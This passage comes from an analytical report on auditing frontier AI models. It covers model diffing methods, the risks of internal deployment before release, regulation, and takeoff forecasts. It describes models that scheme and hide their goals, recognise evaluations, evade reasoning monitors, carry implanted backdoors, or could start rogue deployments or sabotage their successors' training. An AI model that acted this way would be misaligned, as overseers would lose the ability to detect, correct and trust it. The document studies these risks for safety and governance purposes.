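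To find such errors, Minder's team divided how well each supposedly new feature explained the old model's activations by how well it explained the new model's. The ratio is near 0 for a concept that is really new and near 1 for one that both models have equally. In the example above it would be $0.09/0.11$, or about 0.8. The team trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Most of the 3,176 features it identified as specific to the chat model failed the test.

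The remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the strongest features across a batch of text, in this case about 100 per token. Training no longer penalizes small decoder vectors, so nothing pushes them to zero, and a concept split into two features counts twice toward the limit. Most of the chat-only features in the new crosscoder passed the test, and they were much easier to understand. One responded when a user stated something false, and another when a user asked the model about its own experiences.

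BatchTopK does not remove every false difference. Barez and colleagues point out that the direction representing a concept can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current methods can't distinguish a rotated concept from a new one. They recommend treating every model-specific feature as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

### Other ways to compare models

Subtracting the old model's activations from the new model's can be enough to reveal the purpose of the training if that training was narrow, as it was for many model organisms. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an agent that received the differences and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the model organisms. An agent without the differences managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. But ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and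 mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data made the agents mostly fail. A normal product update involves broad training, so this method might miss important changes.

Another method exaggerates the change. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* uses logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. It adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the difference between the models to the new model's scores:

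$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}}).$$

If training raised a token's score from 1 to 1.5, amplification with $\alpha = 1$ raises it to 2. A behaviour too rare to appear in tests may then become common enough to notice.

In 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken extended diffing to unrelated models by comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Their crosscoder used 131,072 features and 100 million pairs of activations. They reserved 5% of the features for each model in advance so that the crosscoder could not blend them into the shared group. Qwen had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda, and weakening it made the model more truthful about Tiananmen Square. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison,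 they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds.

Most of the model-specific features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended partly on the random starting point used to train the crosscoder. In three training runs with different starting points, the Chinese feature appeared every time, but the American one appeared only twice. The researchers recommend using the method to decide what to investigate, then following up with other tests.

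Comparing outputs may work about as well for some purposes. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model described the differences between two models' answers about as accurately as a method based on sparse autoencoders. According to the paper, neither method has been stress-tested enough to serve as a safety audit by itself.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that writes its own prompts to find differences between models. It found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when refusing to help with weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm. The agent seldom reported differences between identical models. When the change was subtle, such as answers about 10% longer, it nearly always did better than an agent that saw only one model. It was better at finding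 what had changed than at identifying the conditions under which the change appeared, which is a serious weakness if the flaw has a rare trigger.

The agent also missed an implanted flaw in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. It correctly reported several other differences, such as shorter answers and less formatting. Google DeepMind's team attributed the miss to the model organism, because the training had changed so much else. But a real update also changes many things at once. *Diff Mining* (2026), which works with differences in logits, similarly describes auditors as likely to face several unknown behaviours, some harmless, with signals that may be weak or deliberately hidden.

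### When an old audit still counts

Suppose auditors cleared the old model and a diff of the new one shows nothing dangerous. They can conclude that the new model is also safe only if the diff is complete, the old audit was right, and the unchanged parts don't combine into new behaviour.

Researchers can partly measure how complete a diff is. Minder and colleagues added the differences their crosscoder had found to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If the diff were complete, the predictions would match the chat model's. The crosscoder closed 78% of the gap for the first nine tokens of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it reconstructed.

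A sparse autoencoder trained directly on the activation differences did much better, closing 88% of the gap, according to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. The remaining 12% could be harmless variation in style, or it could include a change that matters for safety. The tests also used only ordinary conversations and one layer of a small model. A feature that fires only on a rare trigger would hardly affect the percentage, so even a score of 99% would not rule out a backdoor.

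The old audit has to be right, because a diff does not show flaws that both models share, and the auditors have decided to skip shared features. The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, missed the model's most concerning behaviours. If auditors had used that version as the baseline for a diff, they could have missed the same behaviours in the next release.

Small errors also add up over several releases. Let $q$ be the chance that the first model has a flaw its audit missed, and $m$ the chance that an update adds a flaw the diff misses. If nobody finds or removes any of these flaws, the chance that the model has at least one after $n$ updates is

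$$1 - (1-q)(1-m)^n.$$

Suppose the original audit leaves a 2% chance of a hidden flaw ($q$), each update has a 5% chance of adding a flaw, and the diff reveals 80% of those added flaws. Each update then has a 1% chance of adding a flaw that the diff misses ($m$). The chance of a hidden flaw rises from 2% to 6.8% after five updates and 11.4% after ten. At the 2026 pace of updates, five take well under a year, so a company that relied on diffs would still need a new audit fairly often.

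One advantage of starting from the old model is that people may have used it for months, which can reveal flaws that no audit found. If a diff showed little change between the two models, some of that experience would apply to the new one, which has no record of use.

The third condition is the hardest to test, because a model can behave differently without acquiring any new concept. In their 2024 diff, Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose decoder vectors pointed in quite different directions in the two models. They suspected the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in a new way.

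Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a clearer case, in which the company used one sparse autoencoder to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. On several tests for misaligned behaviour, features for fake or suspicious content were among those that had grown most. Anthropic thinks the model may already have been able to recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition became more prominent later. A crosscoder might well have classed such features as shared by both versions.

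Measuring how strongly shared features fire would catch some of these cases, but only on text that brings out the difference. Anthropic saw very little change between the two snapshots on documents like those used in pretraining, so a diff based only on such documents would have made the models look almost the same.

Auditors can also check for new combinations by comparing behaviour directly. *RADE* (2026) proposes testing every update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh one, and defines behavioural drift as

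$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ produces for request $x$, such as answering, declining or taking an action. If none of 3,000 random requests has a different outcome, the auditors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. That could still mean a thousand changed outcomes in a million requests. The measure also misses changes within one type of outcome. A model that starts to write sabotaged code is still answering, so *RADE* recommends scoring the content of the answers as well.

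### What a diff would cost

The time a diff saves depends mostly on how many features changed. The comparison below assumes a dictionary of a million features, as in the diff of Claude 3 Sonnet.

- A fine-tuned successor has 4,500 new features and 3,000 shared ones that it uses differently.
- A newly pretrained model has 50,000 new features. This is the 5% that Jiralerspong and Bricken set aside, which was a design choice and not a measurement.
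- An agent screens these features and passes 10% to experts, who spend ten minutes on each. In the experiments by Bricken and colleagues, Claude flagged between 8% and 17% of changed features.
- A diff also needs 100 expert hours of behavioural tests.
- A fresh audit takes 500 expert hours, a low reading of the "many hundreds" that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview.
- Ten experts work eight hours a day. Training a crosscoder takes three working days, and so does preparing new tools for a fresh audit of a newly pretrained model.

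| | Expert hours | Days of expert work | Days to prepare tools | Total working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned successor, fresh audit | 500 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuned successor, diff | 225 | 2.8 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Newly pretrained model, fresh audit | 500 | 6.3 | 3 | 9.3 |
| Newly pretrained model, diff | 933 | 11.7 | 3 | 14.7 |

For the fine-tuned successor, the diff saves more than half of the expert time but only half a day of calendar time. If the company trained the crosscoder on a nearly finished checkpoint and it still worked on the final model, the diff would take about three days, less than half as long as the fresh audit. For the newly pretrained model, the diff takes longer than a fresh audit. On these assumptions, a diff saves expert time only if fewer than 24,000 features (2.4% of the dictionary) have changed.

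The result depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. With ten million features and the same proportions, even the diff of the fine-tuned successor would take 1,350 expert hours. Agents would have to do much more of the judging, and auditors would need to know how often the agents dismissed a feature that mattered. The preparation time is also a guess. *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* describes running all its training and experiments in under an hour on one graphics card, but the model had only 33 million parameters.

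For a newly pretrained model, developers could instead compare the model with earlier snapshots of itself. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used crosscoders to track features across pretraining snapshots, which could help auditors see when a worrying concept appeared. But there is no clean audit result to carry forward unless somebody has audited an earlier snapshot of the model.

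### Diffs in real release decisions

No developer appears to have released a model without a new audit because an internal diff made one unnecessary. Anthropic came closest to using a diff in a release decision with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its audit of that model's internals before release was, to the company's knowledge, the first for a frontier model. The diff showed growth in features for fake content, which was one of two reasons the team focused on the model's awareness of being tested. In later experiments, suppressing that awareness made misaligned behaviour more common, while suppressing ten random features as a control produced no misaligned actions.

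The diff also gave a little reassurance, since no features for deception or secrecy had grown over training. Anthropic did not treat this as conclusive and called the experiments "far from airtight". It also tested the final model's behaviour extensively. The main diff compared two snapshots of the same model, so there was no earlier clearance to carry over.

Later assessments have followed the same pattern. Anthropic reported how Claude Sonnet 5 differed from Sonnet 4.6, including that it resisted misuse better and gave slightly more discouraging answers. Anthropic still tested the new model to make these comparisons.

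Anthropic applied an earlier snapshot's test results to the released Mythos Preview on the basis of similar benchmark scores, and it carried over only evidence about capabilities. To carry over evidence about hidden goals, the company would need a diff that meets all three conditions, and current methods don't produce one.

Outsiders would also need to know which version the auditors examined and what had changed since. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for assessing AI providers, including whether a model card names the exact version evaluated and whether the provider describes safety-relevant differences between versions. If a provider reused an old audit without publishing this information, outsiders would have to trust its comparison of the versions without being able to check it.

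## When models are used inside the company before release

Companies usually start using a new model internally before releasing it. Within days of finishing training, the model may be writing code, running experiments and helping to train its successor. This internal use creates risks that an audit timed for the public release cannot prevent. To prevent them, the audit has to finish before internal use begins, which makes $w$ much shorter.

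### One model from pretraining to release

Few companies publish when internal use of a model began, but Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Date | Stage | What auditors could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Not published | Pretraining | Snapshots of an unfinished model |
| Not published | Post-training | Later snapshots, closer to the final model |
| About 23 February 2026 | 24-hour review | The version that staff were about to use |
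| 24 February 2026 | First widespread internal use | Transcripts of real work as well |
| 7 April 2026 | Release to selected partners | The released version |

An audit that began with the 24-hour review would have had 43 days before the release, but only one day before staff started using the model. If the audit had taken the EU code's standard of 20 business days, it would have finished around 23 March, two weeks before the release and almost four weeks after the first internal use.

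The earlier deadline also shortens the available time $T$. In the invented example in the first section, starting acceptance early reduced the required time to 13 months, one month less than the 14 available. If the public release were at month 14 and internal use began 42 days before it, the deadline would fall between months 12 and 13, before the evidence was ready.

A lot of work on the next model can happen in 42 days. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 105 days after its staff began using Mythos Preview, and 40% of that time had passed before any partner had access to Mythos Preview. It is unclear how much the older model contributed to the newer one. In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5.5 was still far from being able to replace its researchers and engineers, and that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development for any sustained period. So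 the models of 2026 probably helped people build their successors rather than building them alone. Anthropic thinks that could change as soon as early 2027.

The gap between internal use and release may also grow. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, gives several reasons in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). Before a release, a company has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and train the model for tasks like designing slides, which do little for AI research. A company racing to build better AI may come to see this work as a distraction. It might also fear that each release will provoke a public backlash over jobs. Even if the gap stayed at 42 days, the difference in ability between internal and released models would grow as progress sped up. But companies still need revenue and customers, and in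 2026 Anthropic released new models every month or two.

### Risks that arise before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised safety policies that focus on testing before release. Such testing works for cars and medical devices because the main danger is to the people who use them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while still inside the company, as a dangerous pathogen can while still in the laboratory. Someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals of its own by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR recommended that companies test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It thought testing before release would probably still be necessary.

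An interpretability audit would help mainly with the risk that a model pursues its own goals. Preventing theft and misuse by employees depends more on security and access controls, since a model with no hidden flaws would still be worth stealing.

Later in 2025, Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on the governance of internal deployment. Its main additional concern was that if a company used unreleased models to automate its own AI research, capabilities might advance quickly without governments or the public noticing.

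In its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR investigated whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR considered what the agents were able to do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected their ability to do so to increase substantially within months.

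The period METR studied ended on 16 March, three weeks before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. The finding is therefore a careful judgement about what was plausible, not a measurement of how often agents would try.

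### What tests of the finished model can miss

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught recent security incidents because the incidents arose much earlier in development. This is a strong argument against relying on late tests, but it does not show that earlier tests would have caught the incidents.

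Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on how a company runs a model as on the model itself. An auditor who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether the company's monitors cover every internal use, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

A model may also be easier to catch earlier in training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers a scheming model, one that pursues its own goals while hiding this from its developers. The finished model can escape detection only if it chooses its moment well enough never to misbehave visibly under effective oversight, and if people can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. If either condition doesn't hold for a checkpoint from the middle of training, auditors could detect the scheming there.

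Apollo thinks scheming is probably substantially easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this. Sheshadri and colleagues' model organisms confessed more readily before their last round of training, but this gives only limited support because the researchers had designed that round to stop them confessing. Nobody has yet seen a coherent schemer emerge from ordinary training, so evaluators don't know exactly what to test for.

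Apollo suggests that outsiders first test checkpoints, then inspect training data and rewards. It also suggests that they review the developers' record of what went wrong and how they responded. The record matters because developers who repeatedly respond to bad-looking reasoning by training on nicer-looking examples may teach the model to hide its reasoning. If a probe then found nothing wrong in the finished model, the result would be much less reassuring, for the same reason as after training directly against the probe.

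This work can run alongside training, so Apollo does not expect it to delay releases. Auditors could also finish much of it before the first internal use. But they would need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets, and for interpretability they would also need activations from unfinished models.

### What companies and laws require

Companies largely set their own conditions for internal use, such as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI used both models internally under controls similar to those for outside users. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, though an unreleased model may have met it earlier.

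California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, explicitly covers internal use. The largest developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law does not require state approval for internal use. Mythos Preview was used internally for 42 days before release, so on a quarterly schedule the whole period could have fallen between two summaries.

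Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market, and lighter evaluations at earlier points that they choose. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* illustrates what a company might promise under the code and SB 53. The framework's imaginary company evaluates its model after each phase of post-training, before giving it to new teams or connecting it to new tools, and before using it to run significant internal operations. These evaluations may be automated, so they could fit into a day, but they would be much less thorough than an audit for hidden goals.

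Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or enters service. Some lawyers think this exemption covers whatever a company does to develop and test an unreleased model. Others argue that a model that writes the company's software every day is already in use, even if the company calls the work research.

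The European Commission's guidelines give some support to broad coverage. As quoted in METR's example framework, they define a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run and require providers to assess and reduce serious risks throughout it. A model that the company never intends to release is a harder case, because the act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that put them on the EU market.

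Neither SB 53 nor the EU code sets a minimum time between training and internal use. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that legislators set one. A company would file a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, then wait before using that version for anything except safety testing. The wait would be 10 days at first and perhaps eventually 90. Ten days is about a third of the code's standard evaluation time, and 90 days would allow three such evaluations in a row. The company could keep training the model during the wait, because annawang argues that having to stop would give it a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

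### Arguments for early internal use

A company can watch its own staff and computers more closely than it can watch millions of customers, and it can withdraw a model from staff without breaking any contracts. METR acknowledged in 2025 that stopping internal use also stops the risks from that use, but that a trained model remains worth stealing even if nobody runs it. OpenAI already monitors internal use for misaligned behaviour, and its *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes extending a similar system to all outside use in which the model operates tools.

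Switching a model off does not undo what it has already done. If the model has started a rogue deployment or tampered with its successor's training data, the company has to find the damage before it can repair it. Monitoring may also be getting harder. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated.

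Outsiders could check whether the monitoring is good enough. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that evaluators continuously assess how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. At the pace of 2026, a company might start using several new models between reports, so these assessments would complement an audit of each model, not replace it.

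Internal use also supplies evidence that an audit needs, as it did with Mythos Preview. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says that developers must be able to claim, among other things, that the model never attempted to subvert their controls during internal deployment. Nobody can support that claim before internal deployment begins, so requiring it for the first internal use would prevent that use from ever starting.

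Companies can get some of this evidence without giving the model real work. OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. Such a simulation offers much more variety than a small set of written tests, and mistakes in it do no harm. But if the model recognises that it is in a simulation, it may behave better than it would on real work.

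A company could also start by giving the model to a few closely monitored staff, while denying it access to the systems that train its successor. Auditors would then see some of the model's real work before it could do the most serious damage. The example framework's checks before each expansion of access would suit this approach, and the strictest check would come before the model begins work on its successor.

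Patel proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has used the current model for at least 90 days. He argues that a model too untrustworthy for customers is certainly too untrustworthy to build a more powerful one, where a mistake could spread to every later model. He would still allow companies time to build safeguards before the release. The rule would give auditors three months of evidence from ordinary users before the riskiest internal use began. But any danger the safeguards failed to contain would reach the public first.

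The remaining objection is that delaying internal use also delays safety research. The newest model may well be the best interpretability agent, and annawang's exception for safety testing might not let that model study others during the wait. But if it is misaligned, its research could be unreliable. UK AISI warns in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* that misaligned systems doing safety research could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. It is developing simulations to test how models would behave when given such work.

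The research time lost by waiting depends on how much better the new agents are. Suppose they work 1.3 times as fast as the old agents, which continue the research during the wait. In a 10-day wait, the old agents do what the new ones would have done in 7.7 days, so the research loses 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would delay the research by about 21 days. If the new agents could do something the old ones could not do at all, that part of the research would lose the full 10 or 90 days.

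## How many months models of AI takeoff leave

Available time $T$ ends when someone first uses a dangerously capable model, so it depends on how fast AI improves once agents can do interpretability research. Much of that improvement may come during *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human abilities. One forecaster may use "fast takeoff" to mean weeks and another to mean years, so the term is little help in planning without an estimate in months.

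The simplest way to do so is to assume that AI research speeds up once and then keeps the new pace. Suppose that at the old pace it would take 24 months to get from capable interpretability agents to a dangerously capable model. At $m$ times the old pace,

$$T = \frac{24}{m} \text{ months},$$

which is 12 months at twice the pace, 8 at three times and 2.4 at ten times. The first part of the acceleration does most of the damage. Going from the old pace to three times that pace costs 16 months, and going on to ten times costs less than six more.

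But the pace is unlikely to stay constant, because better AI can do better research on AI.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Most models of takeoff adapt an equation that economists use for technological progress. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, derive theirs from semi-endogenous growth, a theory in which progress comes from research and ideas get harder to find. Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software, so that if $S$ doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With $R$ for the number of researchers and $k$ for a constant, the equation in its simplest form is

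$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}.$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for adding researchers in parallel. If $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If $\lambda = 0.5$, they are only 41% faster, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Amdahl's law describes one source of this penalty. The number $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of $S$ takes $2^{\beta}$ times as much research as the doubling before it.

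Dividing by $S$ gives the growth rate, $g = k R^{\lambda} S^{-\beta}$. While people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, $R$ rises in step with $S$, and

$$g \propto S^{\lambda - \beta}.$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, every improvement makes the next one come sooner, and if it is smaller, growth slows. Forecasters often combine the two numbers into the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, and ask whether $r$ is above 1.

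Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a simple example in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. One AI researcher takes three months to write three research papers, which double the efficiency of its own software, so the company can run two of them. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two researchers finish it in two months and progress accelerates ("foom"). If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows ("fizzle"). Research has diminishing returns in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

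The table continues both patterns for ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient. It also adds two bottlenecks to the first pattern. One is a parallel penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$. The other is computing power for experiments, which the calculation treats as fixed and as important as labour, so four times the labour yields only twice the research.

| Work for the second doubling | Bottlenecks | Length of the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
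|---|---|---|---|
| 4 papers | None | 2 months | 9 months |
| 4 papers | Parallel penalty | 2.8 months | 23 months |
| 4 papers | Parallel penalty and fixed computing power | 3.4 months | 53 months |
| 8 papers | None | 4 months | 151 months |

The second doubling takes two to four months in every row, but the time for ten doublings ranges from nine months to more than 12 years. Someone who saw only the first two doublings would need very precise measurements to tell these futures apart. Either bottleneck alone would leave the first pattern accelerating, though much more gently, but both together would make it slow down.

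In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into nine months. Software cannot improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden include a parameter for how far it is from its effective limits. Davidson estimated this by asking people how far software might surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he accepted that the uncertainty is much wider than the paper's simulations assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

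### Computing power and training runs

How much computing power slows research depends on whether clever researchers can make up for a lack of it. In the table they partly can, and with enough labour research can go as fast as one likes. Suppose instead that labour and experiments work more like two halves of a recipe. If $L$ and $C$ are labour and computing power relative to today, one such formula for the speed of research is

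$$\frac{2}{1/L + 1/C}.$$

With $C = 1$, a hundred times as much labour makes research 1.98 times as fast, and no amount of labour can make it more than twice as fast. Davidson described an extreme version of a view he often heard from economists, on which even unlimited AI labour could not make progress more than two or three times as fast. On that view, a 24-month gap could not shrink below eight months unless computing power also grew faster.

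Davidson considered the need for expensive experiments the strongest objection to a fast takeoff, but not a decisive one. Abundant labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop runs once the result is clear, and spend weeks getting more out of each result. Many improvements, such as better prompting, need few large experiments. He also pointed out that nobody has good evidence on this, because hardly any field has suddenly gained a large number of researchers while everything else stayed the same.

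New algorithms may also require training a model from scratch, which can take months. Companies could shorten the run, though the model would be somewhat worse. In Davidson's example, research has made training 10,000 times as efficient, so cutting a three-month run to one month would still leave a 3,333-fold gain. This works only if the software gains are large, because the same cut would cancel a threefold gain entirely.

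### Estimates made before 2026

Davidson's first detailed model of takeoff, also from 2023, was "compute-centric". It treated AI's abilities as depending mainly on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. He defined takeoff as the time between AI being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to do all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

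In the talk, he suggested that software progress might become ten times as fast once AI could do all the cognitive work of researchers at an AI company. Training efficiency had been improving by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so ten years' worth of progress in one year would be a ten-thousandfold gain. He compared that to going from GPT-2 to almost GPT-4 in a year, but starting from a system that could already do the work of top researchers. Even a fizzle could temporarily reach this speed.

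The evidence on whether $r$ is above 1 was thin. Davidson cited Epoch AI's analysis of image-recognition algorithms, in which the second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the first. That puts $r$ slightly above 1 for image recognition, but the data were very noisy and came from a much narrower kind of software. Eth and Davidson argued from empirical evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

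Davidson and Houlden then estimated how much progress such feedback would produce, starting when AI has fully automated AI research. They ask how many years of progress at the recent pace would fit into less than one year, rather than how long it would take to reach a fixed final milestone. They put the chance of more than three years' worth at about 60%, and of more than ten years' worth at about 20%, according to *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a summary from Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper. At a steady three years of progress per year, the 24-month gap would close in eight months. The estimates cover only gains from software, so more chips would raise them. But they call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

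*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, depicted AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence in about 12 months, over the course of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, found that quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they revised the figure to about 75%, which would shorten the takeoff to 16 months.

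### What METR measured at Anthropic

Better evidence on the pace of research came from inside a company. A METR team spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic, working the combined hours of roughly two and a half full-time employees, and interviewed staff about 15 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. If that pace held steady, the 24-month gap would take 12 months to cross, with a range of 8 to 18.

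The main public measurement behind the estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, which would stretch the 12 months to 17. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

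The measurement also depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. Including the unreleased models makes a sustained acceleration much more plausible. Outsiders who track only releases might therefore notice a takeoff late.

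METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but some researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic redacted details of bottlenecks from METR's report, so outsiders can't fit the equation's parameters to the data.

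### Why doubling the pace takes much more than double the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that twice the pace implies a far larger change in how fast people work. Cotra reasons backwards in three steps.

Progress comes from both software and computing power. If only software speeds up, it has to more than double its pace to double the total. Let $s$ be the share of progress that came from software before the acceleration. The required software speed-up $x$ satisfies

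$$(1 - s) + s\,x = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1+s}{s}.$$

That is 2.5 if software contributed two-thirds of the progress and 3 if it contributed half. Cotra allows for 2 to 3, because some of the acceleration has other causes.

Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments do not speed up, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates about ten times, but calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic staff have informally reported about 12.

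Cotra's tenfold increase means that each researcher does ten days of work in one calendar day. Hiring nine more people per researcher would achieve much less, because of the parallel penalty.

The argument assumes that labour can partly replace experiments. If research worked like the recipe formula, no amount of labour could have made software progress 2.5 times as fast. So if AI caused most of the acceleration, METR's figures are evidence against a ceiling as low as two. They do not yet rule out a ceiling of three, under which a 24-month gap would still last at least eight months.

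### Forecasts revised in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts three times in 2026. It uses several milestones:

- An *Automated Coder* is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss its human software engineers to do so.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
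- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because agents had improved faster than expected at long coding tasks (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August his median was November 2027, while Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Lifland gave a 10% chance of a date after October 2070.

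One of their methods is simple enough to work through. It takes the speed-up that AI gives to coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. In August, Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the speed-up that corresponds to an Automated Coder at 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, so

$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

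which leads to May 2028. If the speed-up had already been 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the same sum would give 13 months. The answer therefore depends heavily on a present-day figure that nobody can measure well.

The August update also changed the main model so that software improvements take effect only after a training run, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely. But the model still underestimated how soon AI would speed up progress. The group now estimates from METR's November report that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times that month, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of that speedup in November.

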